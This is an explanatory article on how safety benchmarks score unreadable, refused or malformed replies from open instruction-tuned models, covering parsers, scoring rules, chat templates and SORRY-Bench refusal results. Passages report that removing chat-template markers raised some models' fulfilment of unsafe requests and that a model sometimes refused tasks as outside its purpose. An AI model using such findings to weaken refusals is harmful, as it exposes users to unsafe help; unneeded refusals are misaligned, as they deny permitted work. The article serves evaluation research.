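# Zero-shot failure of open instruction-tuned models on safety evaluations

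## How a safety test reads a model's answer, and what happens when it cannot

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model trained only on raw text will often continue a question with more questions, like those on a worksheet. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning, so that it answers the question.

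Some developers keep the finished model on their own servers. Others, such as Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, publish the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. An open instruction-tuned model is one that has been further trained to follow instructions and whose weights anyone can download. Whoever downloads it also has to lay out the prompt, cap the length of replies, and check that the model is safe for the job at hand. A hosted service does this work without users seeing it.

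Safety tests come in two common forms. A multiple-choice test measures the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and a harm test measures how often it complies with requests it should decline. Testers can run either form zero-shot, with a prompt that only states the task, or few-shot, with a few worked examples before the question ("five-shot" means five). Without examples to show what an answer should look like, some open models return nothing, repeat one phrase, or give a sensible answer in a form that the scoring code does not recognise. The tester must still decide how to record these responses, and that decision can change the same model's published safety figure by tens of percentage points.

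### From question to score

*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish norms that bind everyone from norms that belong to one culture. One example is the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The correct label is SPECIFIC, because the rule comes from Chinese dining etiquette, where the gesture recalls a funeral rite.

The test's code first inserts this norm into a fixed prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert in cross-cultural anthropology, defines the labels UNIVERSAL and SPECIFIC, and specifies a two-part reply with the headings "Label:" and "Reasoning:". It contains no worked example, so the test is zero-shot.

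An open model's prompt also needs the chat template used in its instruction tuning, which is the special tokens and layout that mark turns. Typically, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it after the user's text, and a third opens the assistant's turn. A hosted service adds these markers itself, but a tester who downloads the weights has to add them, and can leave them out or use the wrong set.

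The model then generates tokens until it produces an end-of-turn marker or reaches the tester's cap on length. A parser then tries to extract the answer from this text. For the chopsticks item, the parser looks for the word after "Label:". If the reply has no such field, the parser searches the whole reply for either keyword, and if that fails too, it records UNKNOWN. If it finds a label, the code compares the label with the answer key and counts the item as right or wrong in the total.

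A harm test uses a second model, called a harm classifier, to label the first model's reply safe or unsafe, because the reply contains no set label or letter to extract. The classifier also makes errors. One task in Liang and colleagues' benchmark works in roughly this way. The model under test assesses a false statement about some culture, and GPT-5.5, as judge, labels the assessment Appropriate, Evasive or Harmful. Because the judge is also a language model, its verdict needs a parser as well. The judge's prompt asked for exactly one word, but the parser was written to find the label inside a longer reply, so it marked 1,166 verdicts on Claude Haiku 4.5 as unreadable. The team later corrected the pattern and recovered all of them without running either model again.

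Parsers differ in which answer formats they accept. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing examinations for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. After removing stray control characters, its parser tries seven rules in a fixed order and accepts the first that yields a valid option. It looks for the full text of an option, then for a label at the start of the reply (as in "3. Tryptophan"), a label alone, a label in a LaTeX box, a label in closing brackets, a phrase such as "the answer is", and finally a circled digit at the end. One pattern is there only to catch "oxed{3}", which is left when some software misreads the start of the LaTeX command `\boxed` as an invisible backspace. The parser does not split a list written as prose, so if a question has two correct options and the model replies "2 and 4" in a sentence,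 the item scores as wrong.

A second language model can extract many of the answers that fixed text patterns miss. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface and through the chat window. Their nine benchmarks include tests of social bias and of sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user. For multiple-choice and numeric questions, they tried text patterns first and used GPT-4o-mini as a back-up. Across qualifying runs, the pipeline extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. Annotators checked 1,280 items, mostly ones the pipeline had marked wrong or unreadable, and agreed with it on 98.7%. However the unreadable replies were scored, the overall average could change by no more than about a tenth of a point, compared with the 3.4-point gap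 the team found between the two interfaces. The study tested strong commercial systems, so these extraction results may not hold for open models.

The parse failure rate, the share of replies from which the parser recovers no valid answer, therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the parser. On the labelling task that includes the chopsticks item, Liang and colleagues could not at first parse 390 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 3,323 replies, or 11.7%. More permissive patterns, applied to the same stored replies, reduced this to 56, or 1.7%.

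### Unusable output, refusals and wrong answers

The replies below are invented answers to the chopsticks item.

| Reply | What it is | What the parser recovers |
|---|---|---|
| (no text) | Empty output | Nothing |
| "Label: Label: Label: Label:" and so on to the length cap | A loop | Nothing |
| "Rice is a staple food for billions of people. To cook it, rinse the grains twice." | Off-task text | Nothing |
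| "Chinese diners avoid this because it looks like a funeral offering. Elsewhere nobody would mind." | The right answer in the wrong format | Nothing |
| "I'm not able to pass judgement on cultural practices." | A coherent refusal | Nothing |
| "Label: UNIVERSAL. Reasoning: Table manners are the same everywhere." | A wrong answer | UNIVERSAL |

The parser treats the first five rows the same way, but they differ in what a reader can learn from them about the model. The empty reply, the loop and the recipe don't show whether the model knows the custom. The fourth reply shows that it does, and a human marker would give it full credit. The fifth reply, a refusal, is a kind of decision stated in plain language, and a reader can judge whether it was a good one. In a harm test, a refusal is usually the result the tester hopes for. It is unreadable only when the test requires a letter or a label.

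Real refusals of this kind can be odd or sensible. When Liang and colleagues asked models to pick a norm's country of origin from a list, Claude Haiku 4.5 often replied that its purpose was software development and technical work. Pattern matching could not extract an answer letter from those refusals, and 486 of the model's replies (14.6%) remained unreadable. Xun and colleagues removed the images from examination questions to see how much models relied on them. Models of the GPT-5 family sometimes returned a correctly formatted reply with an empty answer list and a note in Japanese that the figure was missing. The benchmark scores such replies as wrong, although declining to answer is more defensible when the figure is missing.

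The parser can also record an answer that the model did not give. If the model replied to the chopsticks item with "This is hardly a universal rule", a plain keyword search could record UNIVERSAL. The parse failure rate does not count these errors, and only a person reading the replies would notice them.

These problems do not affect all open models. Liang and colleagues tested 21 models, ten of them with open weights, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek V3.2. None of the ten produced an unreadable reply on any task. The four models that did were all hosted, three from Anthropic and one from Google. A much smaller open model does badly in a study of simulated survey answers, described below, where the required format is also harder to produce.

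### Five rules for an unreadable answer

Suppose a model takes a safety test of 1,000 four-option questions. The parser can read 600 of the replies, of which 480 are right and 120 wrong, but it cannot read the other 400.

| Treatment of the 400 unreadable answers | Calculation | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |
| Replaced by a random guess | (480 + 100) / 1,000 | 58% |
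| Excluded | 480 / 600 | 80% |
| Counted as correct | (480 + 400) / 1,000 | 88% |

Random guessing, which the multiple-choice benchmark SafetyBench uses, adds 100 correct answers on average because one guess in four is right. The gap between the scores under the strictest and most generous rules always equals the parse failure rate, here 40 percentage points, because those rules differ only in how they score unreadable items. A reader who knows that rate and any one of the four scores can work out the other three. Without the rate, a score of 80% could come from a model that answered every question or one that answered only ten and got eight right.

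Xun and colleagues use the strictest rule, counting refusals, parse failures, software errors such as timeouts, and missing outputs as wrong. They argue that this holds every model to the same number of questions and stops models from raising their scores by abstaining on the hard ones. They add that a licensing examination measures correct answers, and a candidate who gives no recoverable answer has not given a correct one. The rule is fair for judging the whole system, but it combines failures of knowledge with failures of format. On questions without images, the open medical model Lingshu-I 8B scored 27.7% and the larger Lingshu 32B scored 65.0%. A hospital cannot tell from these two scores alone how much of the gap is due to medical knowledge and how much, if any, to format.

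At the other extreme, *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) counts unreadable replies as correct. The tool searches for types of question that a model reliably gets wrong, in benchmarks that can generate endless variants of each type. It has a budget of 20,000 model calls and directs more of them to the types where it finds errors. If an unreadable reply counted as an error, the search would concentrate on questions that only disrupt the answer format and report those as the model's weak spots. GPT-5 mini, one of the two OpenAI models in the study, gave unreadable replies to 4.6%, 7.8% and 9.3% of questions on the three benchmarks. Lundy and colleagues attribute the highest rate, on grid puzzles, to long reasoning that never put the final answer in the required box.

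The rule is sound for steering a search, but it would be dangerous for reporting safety, because a model that never used the box would have an error rate of zero.

Liang and colleagues get nearly the same result by a different method. They keep unreadable replies in the denominator but do not count them as errors. This makes some sense, because their errors are specific mistakes, such as treating a universal protection as a local custom, and an unreadable reply contains no such mistake. In the worked example, the error rate would be 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. But for the labelling task they define accuracy as one minus the error rate, which gives 88%, the same figure as counting every unreadable reply as correct.

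The rule does not affect results for the seventeen models with no unreadable replies, but it can for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the country-of-origin task, this model has the lowest rate of attributing customs to the wrong country, at 12.0%, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.9%. If its unreadable replies were spread evenly across the norms, dividing by only the readable replies would raise its rate to about 14.1%, and the two models would switch ranks.

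The fourth approach is to exclude unreadable replies, on the argument that they are no evidence of what the model knows and so should not count for or against it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, use exclusion for their main results and then test its effect. They ask language models to stand in for people answering two large surveys, the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey across 63 countries. One version of the prompt requires the model to return a probability for every possible answer in JSON, a strict data format. For Llama-3.1-8B, 57% of replies on the American survey and 85% on the international one were invalid. Llama-3.3-70B produced no invalid replies with the same prompts. Replies were limited to 100 tokens, which is tight for a ten-point scale if the model writes any preamble. That limit may explain some of the invalid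 replies, but it cannot be the only cause, since the larger model had the same limit.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy both with the invalid replies excluded and with each counted as a failed prediction. They do this because the invalid replies "may not be missing at random", and because a simulated respondent who has to supply a usable answer has failed when it supplies none.

| Model and survey | Invalid replies | Accuracy, invalid replies excluded | Accuracy, invalid replies counted wrong |
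|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, General Social Survey | 57% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, World Values Survey | 85% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, World Values Survey | 40% | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Reporting both figures requires one extra column and lets readers choose the one that fits their purpose, which none of the single-number rules allows. This seems the best of the five options for a benchmark of open models, where the parse failure rate may range from zero to more than half.

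### The same choice in a harm test

Suppose the model receives 1,000 harmful requests. It refuses 450, gives a harmful reply to 150, and returns unusable text for the other 400. The safety failure rate, here the share of requests that the test counts as failures, again depends on how the test counts the 400 unusable replies.

| Treatment of the 400 unusable replies | Calculation | Safety failure rate |
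|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | (150 + 400) / 1,000 | 55% |
| Excluded | 150 / 600 | 25% |
| Counted as safe | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |

A second model that gave 800 refusals, 200 harmful replies and no unusable text would have a failure rate of 20% under any rule. The first model is safer than this one if unusable text counts as safe, and more dangerous otherwise. A buyer who saw only the headline figures, 15% and 20%, would pick the first model, which gave unusable replies to two requests in five.

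Each of the three figures is useful for some question. The 15% figure correctly measures how often this exact set-up gives a user harmful text, because gibberish gives nobody instructions for anything. It is nearly useless for predicting what the model would do if someone repaired the prompt. The 400 broken replies might have become refusals or harmful answers, and an attacker has every reason to make the repair. Where failing to answer is itself dangerous, as when a person in distress writes to a support service, the relevant figure is 55%. Problems arise when a paper reports how often the exact set-up produced harmful text and readers take that as the rate for a repaired prompt. The rule that counts unusable text as safe would also give a perfect safety score to a model that returned nothing.

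Something similar happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the task with false statements about cultures, where a reply is harmful if it accepts the false statement or corrects it with further misinformation. Haiku had the lowest rate of harmful replies of the 21 models, at 25.4%, but the judge also labelled 19.8% of its replies evasive, while no other model exceeded 0.9%. The evasive replies were mostly coherent refusals, but they lower the harm rate just as unusable text does, because they stay in the denominator and never count as harmful. Excluding them raises Haiku's rate to 31.7%, above the 29.0% of OpenAI's o3-mini. Liang and colleagues therefore leave Haiku out of their comparison of harm rates and recommend that such benchmarks separately report how often a model does the task at all.

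### Why leaving replies out skews the result

Excluding unreadable replies is neutral only if they are spread randomly across the test items, and there is rarely reason to expect that. A long or difficult question tends to produce a long reply, which may hit the length cap or depart from the requested format. A question in an unusual language or layout can also lead to an unreadable reply.

Suppose half of the 1,000 questions in the multiple-choice example are easy and half are hard. The model can correctly answer 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and within each half the readable replies are typical of the rest.

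| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Readable replies | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Right answers among them | 405 | 75 | 480 |
| Right answers if every reply were readable | 450 | 250 | 700 |

Excluding unreadable replies gives a score of 480 out of 600, or 80%, but the model's true accuracy on the full test is 70%. The score is ten points too high because easy questions account for three quarters of the remaining replies but only half of the test. None of the four rules in the earlier table gives 70%.

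The size of the error has a compact formula. Let *r* be the chance that the reply to an item is readable, and *a* the chance that the model has the right answer to it. Then:

accuracy after exclusion = average of *a* + covariance of *r* and *a* / average of *r*

The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together across items. If readability is unrelated to difficulty, the covariance is zero and excluding replies causes no error. Here it is 0.06 and the average of *r* is 0.6, so the error is 0.06 / 0.6, or ten percentage points. For a given covariance, the error grows as more replies are excluded, because the average of *r* is the denominator.

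In a harm test, excluding unusable replies can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose half of the 1,000 requests are blunt and half are wrapped in a long role-play. The model complies with 10% of the blunt requests and 70% of the disguised ones, but it gives usable replies to 450 of the blunt requests and only 150 of the disguised ones. The test then finds 45 harmful replies in the first group and 105 in the second. That makes 150 harmful replies out of 600 usable ones, the 25% in the earlier table. If every reply had been usable, the rate would have been 40%. Exclusion lowers the rate because most of the unusable replies are to disguised requests, where the model is least safe.

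A tester who knows which kinds of item lose the most replies can correct for part of this by computing the rate within each kind and averaging those rates in the test's original proportions. In Liang and colleagues' figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 was evasive on 28.8% of statements that credited a custom to the wrong country and 21.9% of those that presented a universal norm as local, but only 10.0% of those that presented a local custom as universal. Haiku also does best on the last kind, with 1.8% harmful replies against more than 40% for each of the other two. Dropping the evasive replies therefore tilts the remaining sample towards the statements that Haiku handles well. Restoring the original proportions gives a harmful rate of about 34.5%, compared with 31.7% when the evasive replies are simply excluded and 25.4% in the raw table. That would put Haiku fifth among the 21 models instead of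 first. The correction still assumes that, within each kind of statement, Haiku would have done as well on the items it avoided as on those it answered, which nobody can check from the replies.

The survey study offers a partial check on whether the items that drew valid replies were easier than the rest. Chen and colleagues compare every model with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people of the same background and never produces an invalid reply. The lookup table was right 38.8% of the time across the whole World Values Survey sample, 40.4% on the items where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a valid reply, and 40.0% on those where Llama-3.1-8B did. The items with valid replies were therefore slightly easier for the lookup table, though the Llama difference could be chance because that model gave only 440 valid replies. On the American survey, the items with valid replies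 from the same Llama model were no easier than the rest (58.6% against 58.9%). The check cannot rule out a larger skew, because items that are easy for a lookup table may not be easy for a language model.

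## Why small open models miss the requested answer format

Open models differ widely in how often they miss a requested format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open instruction-tuned models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, zero-shot on 15 English benchmarks.

The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics. They show how format failures arise but don't measure refusal or harm. TruthfulQA is the closest to a safety test, since it checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

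### Parse failures across 36 models

In the multiple-choice tests, the prompt contains the question, the lettered options, and an instruction to end with "Final answer: X", where X is the chosen letter. The model may reason first. The software takes the most probable token at every step and stops at 2,048 tokens. A parser then searches for "Final answer:" and captures whatever follows. The code compares the captured text with the answer key, or counts the item as a parse failure if the words are missing.

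The table shows the share of each selected model's replies that the parser could not read. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, MMLU-Pro has harder questions with up to ten answer options, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH has competition problems with no answer options.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 68.2% |
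| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 38.7% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 69.9% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 43.7% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 1B | 5.0% | 26.0% | 36.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3 3B | 8.1% | 47.4% | 32.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 92.1% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.7% | 15.8% | 22.3% | 11.1% |
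| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3% | 17.4% | 51.1% | 15.8% |

EuroLLM is a family of models built for European languages. Its 1.7B model missed the requested answer format on nearly every ARC-Challenge question, while its 9B model missed it on none. The 1.7B model also missed the format on 66.3% of TruthfulQA items, so it would have had the same problem on a safety-related test.

### What a semantic judge recovers

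To find out how often unreadable replies contained the right answer, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, compare each reply with the reference answer, ignoring the reply's format. Eleven people gave 3,212 labels to a sample of the replies, and 97.5% of those labels matched Nemotron's. The team then used about a million of Nemotron's labels to train a much smaller model, with 210M parameters, which is the judge in the paper's title. It is a BERT-type model, which reads a whole text and classifies it rather than continuing it, and it outputs the probability that a reply is correct.

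Across the multiple-choice tests, the parser and exact matching agreed with Nemotron's verdicts on 88.8% of replies, and the judge agreed on 97.7%. The gain is much larger for the models with the worst formatting. Agreement rises from 70.2% to 99.5% for EuroLLM 1.7B on ARC-Challenge, and from 83.4% to 96.5% for Llama-3 3B on MMLU-Pro. These figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because it was trained on Nemotron's labels and is also scored against them. On ARC-Challenge, the human annotators agreed with Nemotron 96.4% of the time, less often than the judge does.

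The effect on the models' scores varies more. The text rule put EuroLLM 1.7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge 29.8 points too low, and parse failures account for 28.2 of those points. The rule couldn't read 97.6% of the model's replies, and about 29% of those (28.2/97.6) were right, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. Most of its answers were therefore wrong as well as unreadable. Llama-3 3B lost 14.0 points to parse failures on MMLU-Pro, where about 30% of its unreadable replies were right, compared with 10% for guessing among ten options. The share was 78% for Llama-3 70B on MATH. Replacing each unreadable answer with a random guess would thus have given EuroLLM 1.7B nearly the right score but left Llama-3 3B's much too low.

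A low parse failure rate does not guarantee a sound score. SmolLM2 1.7B wrote the required words in every ARC-Challenge reply but still lost 57.2 points, all at the matching step. The parser captures anything after "Final answer:", but the code accepts only an exact match with the key, so a line such as "Final answer: B) Mercury" would probably parse and then score as wrong. When the team used the judge only on replies the parser could not read, agreement on multiple-choice tests rose only from 88.8% to 90.5%, because most of the errors were in replies that had parsed.

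Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that model size, the mix of instruction data and the alignment method may explain the formatting failures, but they did not vary any of these separately. Evidence on the causes therefore has to come mostly from other experiments.

### Instructions phrased unlike those in training

Instruction tuning may teach a model to respond to the particular wordings in its training set, rather than the general relation between a request and a suitable reply that developers hope it learns. If so, a tester's new wording has less influence on the next token, and the reply tends towards the form that usually followed similar requests in training.

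Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, using models that are now obsolete. They collected 319 instructions for standard benchmark tasks, written by 36 graduate students in language processing. They then compared the accuracy of Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 models when given these instructions and when given instructions from the models' own training data.

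The paper reports an average loss of over five points, but the five main models had overall losses of between 2.2 and 5.6 points, with a mean of about 3.8. Losses varied widely between tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, no model lost more than 2.2 points, and one gained slightly. When the task was to sort a text into one of several categories, the two Alpaca models lost 15.7 and 14.0 points. Sun and colleagues found that the new MMLU instructions produced internal representations close to those of the familiar instructions, while the instructions for the other tasks produced more distant ones. This is consistent with the idea that the losses occur because the instructions are unfamiliar.

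Researchers gave the largest Flan-T5 model instructions it had already seen that were written for a different task but called for the same type of output. On average, the model performed better with these than with correct instructions it had not seen. A wrong instruction can't help a model understand a task, so the familiar wording may have helped by prompting the right form of answer.

The experiment is good evidence that unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy, at least in the models it tested. But Sun and colleagues did not count replies that could not be parsed, so it is only plausible that unfamiliar wording also causes such replies in 2026 models.

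### Competing habits

A model can also have learned another form of answer so strongly that the format request does not override it. In one reading test, for example, the prompt gave Llama-3 1B a passage on psychology, asked what "the ISA" was, and requested a final-answer line with the exact words from the passage. The model wrote one long, sensible sentence explaining Identity Structure Analysis, which would have satisfied a person asking in conversation. It left out the final-answer line, so the parser found no answer.

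One such reply doesn't show how common the conversational habit is, but there is better evidence for a narrower habit. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 open instruction-tuned models the same questions with three kinds of option label: letters, numbers and Roman numerals. The instructions were simple, such as "Respond with only the letter." A reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right label.

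Accuracy on MMLU averaged 63.1% when the answer options were labelled with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals, even though the labels have no bearing on what a model knows. Ten of the 20 models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing when the options had Roman numerals, as did five with letters and none with numbers.

Lim and Lim then examined the replies on MMLU-Pro. With numbered options, 98.8% of replies consisted of a permitted label, but with lettered options only 51.2% did. Qwen 2.5 3B replied with a permitted letter 7.1% of the time. Counting numerals as acceptable raises its share to 96.9%, so in about nine out of ten replies the model gave just a number where the prompt asked for a letter. The same change raises Llama 3.1 8B's share from 15.0% to 91.0%.

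In another version of the test, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels, so a model could do no better than pick one at random. Seventeen models averaged 23.3% with number labels, close to the expected 25%, but only 13.9% with letter labels. Lack of knowledge can't explain that eleven-point shortfall from 25%, so the models must have failed to produce one of the four letters or chosen unevenly among them.

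The study's methods make the failures look worse than they would in ordinary use. Exact matching rejects "B." as well as "2", and most parsers are less strict. The team also compressed the models to four bits per parameter to fit them on one graphics card, which can degrade output. Some of the figures for Phi-3 14B contradict each other. One table gives the model 30.5% accuracy with letters on MMLU-Pro, while another shows that it never produced a permitted letter on that benchmark. The preference for numerals also appears in the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, so it doesn't depend on this model.

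The source of the preference is less certain. Lim and Lim compared five of the models with their base versions, which had no instruction tuning. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label types in only five. They conclude that the preference comes from the initial training on raw text. The comparison supports this, but with only five models it doesn't rule out a contribution from the tuning data.

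Showing models the format with three worked examples in the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose for 15 of the 20 models, but the improvement was not statistically significant for any of the three label types.

A habit of this kind would also explain why 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's replies on MATH could not be parsed, the oddest figure in the table of parse failures. Most of those replies contained the right answer, so the model had solved the problem but had not ended its solution in the requested format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues do not say what it wrote instead.

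### Length and stopping

If the end-of-turn marker never becomes the most probable next token, a reply runs on to the length cap. Repetition makes this worse, because a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes likely to appear again. Prompts that ask for a closing line are especially likely to fail, because the reply may reach the cap before the model writes the line used for parsing.

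*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) counts two kinds of "critical errors", which make a reply unusable, on the 1,000 queries in the Just-Eval test set. One is endless generation, detected when a reply reaches the 2,048-token limit. The other is computer code that the query did not ask for.

| Model and version | Endless generation | Stray code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
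| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 4.75% | 19.00% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, base | 13.50% | 23.50% | 37.00% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 2.10% | 0.50% | 2.60% |

The two high totals that the study reports under the heading "zero-shot" come from the base models, though a reader could easily take them for results from instruction-tuned models. The tuned versions, which ran with their proper chat templates, rarely produced either fault. This is direct evidence that instruction tuning teaches a model when to stop and what kind of text to write. It also means that these two faults can't account for much of EuroLLM 1.7B's 97.6% failure rate on ARC-Challenge, unless the model behaves very differently on multiple-choice questions.

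Larger models may have a different problem with length. OLMo-3 32B missed the format on 0.3% of ARC-Challenge questions, 17.4% of MMLU-Pro, 51.1% of GPQA and 80.0% of AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. On the harder questions, the model's reasoning may have hit the 2,048-token cap before the final-answer line. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues do not report how many replies hit the cap or what happened with a higher one. The cap may also not be the full explanation, since Nemotron judged about 44% of OLMo-3 32B's unreadable GPQA replies correct, so many of them had reached an answer.

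Asking for only the final-answer line would keep replies short, but it stops the model from writing out its working. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this stricter request cut average accuracy from 73.6% to 43.1%.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen's test set also includes 200 unsafe requests, and GPT-4 rated the safety of the replies from 1 (worst) to 5. The base version of EuroLLM 1.7B scored 2.88 and the tuned version 1.63, so the base version looked safer despite producing far more broken output. Ponce and Etchegoyhen tentatively attribute the tuned model's low score to EuroLLM's lack of preference alignment, a further stage of training on which replies people prefer. They also warn that the base models' safety scores may partly reflect noise in the rating of poor text. The published figures don't show whether broken replies raised the base score. The base models' error rates probably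 cover only the 800 ordinary queries, since 4.75% of all 1,000 would be 47.5 queries.

### Little training in the test's language

When a model has been trained on few instructions in a language, its replies may switch language, drift off topic or fail to stop. Ponce and Etchegoyhen's results support this for base models. The base version of EuroLLM 9B made critical errors on 2.2% of English queries, 15.2% of Spanish ones and 19.1% of French ones. English made up about half of its training text, and French and Spanish about 6% each.

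Instruction tuning removed nearly all of the difference. The tuned EuroLLM 9B made critical errors on 0.9% of Spanish queries and 0.6% of French ones, compared with 3.9% of English ones. Spanish and French have plenty of text, so the result may not carry over to languages with much less. The study included Basque but reports no critical errors for it.

As a rough check over a wider range of languages, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran a version of MMLU in 12 languages and compared the text rule with Nemotron's verdicts. Agreement varied little, from 89.8% of replies in English to 88.1% in Hindi and 86.4% in Vietnamese. But this measure can miss format failures in languages the model handles less well, because both methods mark a wrong answer as wrong even when the parser can't read it. The more questions a model gets wrong, the less its formatting affects agreement. For tuned models in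 languages with little training text, this cause is still only plausible, and it cannot explain the failures on English tests.

### How much size explains

Size matters most among the smallest models. SmolLM2 failed on 98.4% of ARC-Challenge items at 135M parameters, 6.7% at 360M and none at 1.7B. EuroLLM improved almost as sharply between 1.7B and 9B. Chen and colleagues' two Llama models, 8B and 70B, showed the same pattern.

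The exceptions are too large to put down to chance. The parser could read nearly all the multiple-choice replies from Qwen-3 0.6B, which is about a third the size of EuroLLM 1.7B. Llama-3 3B had a higher parse failure rate than Llama-3 1B on five of the six multiple-choice tests, and OLMo-3 32B did worse than OLMo-3 7B on GPQA. In Ponce and Etchegoyhen's English test, the tuned EuroLLM 9B reached the length cap 3.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the tuned 1.7B version. In 2023, Sun and colleagues found that the loss from unfamiliar instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80M to 11B parameters.

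Training can change how well a model handles an answer format, even when its size stays the same. Lim and Lim tested three successive releases of Mistral 7B, and accuracy on MMLU with lettered options rose from 25.7% to 43.0% and then 56.6%. With numbered options it rose much less, from 49.6% to 58.6%, so most of the improvement was in handling the letters. Med42, a medical version of Llama 8B, scored 57.9% with letters, compared with 29.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

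The requested format can change which model in a family complies most often. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked for a final-answer line on MMLU-Pro, the parser failed on 47.4% of replies from Llama-3 3B and 6.0% from Llama-3 70B. When Lim and Lim asked for a bare letter on the same benchmark, the 3B model complied 90.2% of the time, while the two 70B versions complied 32.2% and 16.2% of the time. The 70B models were run in compressed form on only about 600 questions each, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

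## Chat templates and prompt formatting in refusal tests

A chat template's markers don't change what a question means to a human reader, but they do change the model's input. The table describes four ways of sending one harmless question. The question and the three layouts around it come from *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026).

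| Version | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Question alone | "What percussion instruments are easy to learn?" |
| Plain-text layout | A sentence explaining that a task follows, the heading "Instruction", the question, the heading "Response" |
| Gemma's chat template | A marker for the start of the text, a marker opening the user's turn, the question, a marker closing that turn, a marker opening the model's turn |
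| Qwen's chat template | A marked-off system message that tells the model it is Qwen, the question between its own markers, a marker opening the assistant's turn |

Ordinary prose does not contain these markers, and the model's next-token probabilities differ across the four versions. During instruction tuning, the model learned from examples to answer, refuse and stop appropriately after the marker that opens its turn. Without that marker, the prompt looks more like the raw text of the initial training. Models differ in how much of the learned behaviour they then keep, and a tester can find out only by measuring it.

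### A refusal test without the template

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, made this measurement on five models that newer releases have replaced. Their benchmark has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories such as fraud, harassment and unqualified medical advice. They balanced the categories because earlier tests had over three times as many items on fraud as on self-harm. They ran 56 models, most of them without a system message, and capped replies at 1,024 tokens. The benchmark's safety failure rate is the fulfilment rate, the share of the 440 instructions for which the reply gives substantial help.

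In a side experiment, the team deleted the template's markers from the prompts.

| Model | Fulfilment rate with the template | Fulfilment rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-70b-instruct | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Llama-2-7b-chat looks safer than either Llama-3 model when prompted with the chat template, but looks the least safe of the five models without it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated runs of 26 open models gave nearly the same scores each time.

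The judge is a more serious worry because it has only two labels, fulfilment and refusal. Xie and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,640 replies they had labelled by hand. They count any reply that does not help with the request as a refusal, including nonsense. When they rewrote the requests in a character code, the fulfilment rate of Mistral-7B-instruct fell from 0.67 to zero. They explain that most models could not understand encoded requests and often replied with gibberish.

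Budathoki and colleagues later found the same effect with this judge in a small experiment of 40 requests. When they altered a Llama model's internal activations, its fulfilment rate fell from 35% to 20%. But nine of the 40 replies were now repetitive or off-topic, up from one before the change, and the judge marked them as non-compliant. Without these replies, the rate falls from 14 in 39 (36%) to 8 in 31 (26%), so about a third of the apparent gain in safety came from incoherent text.

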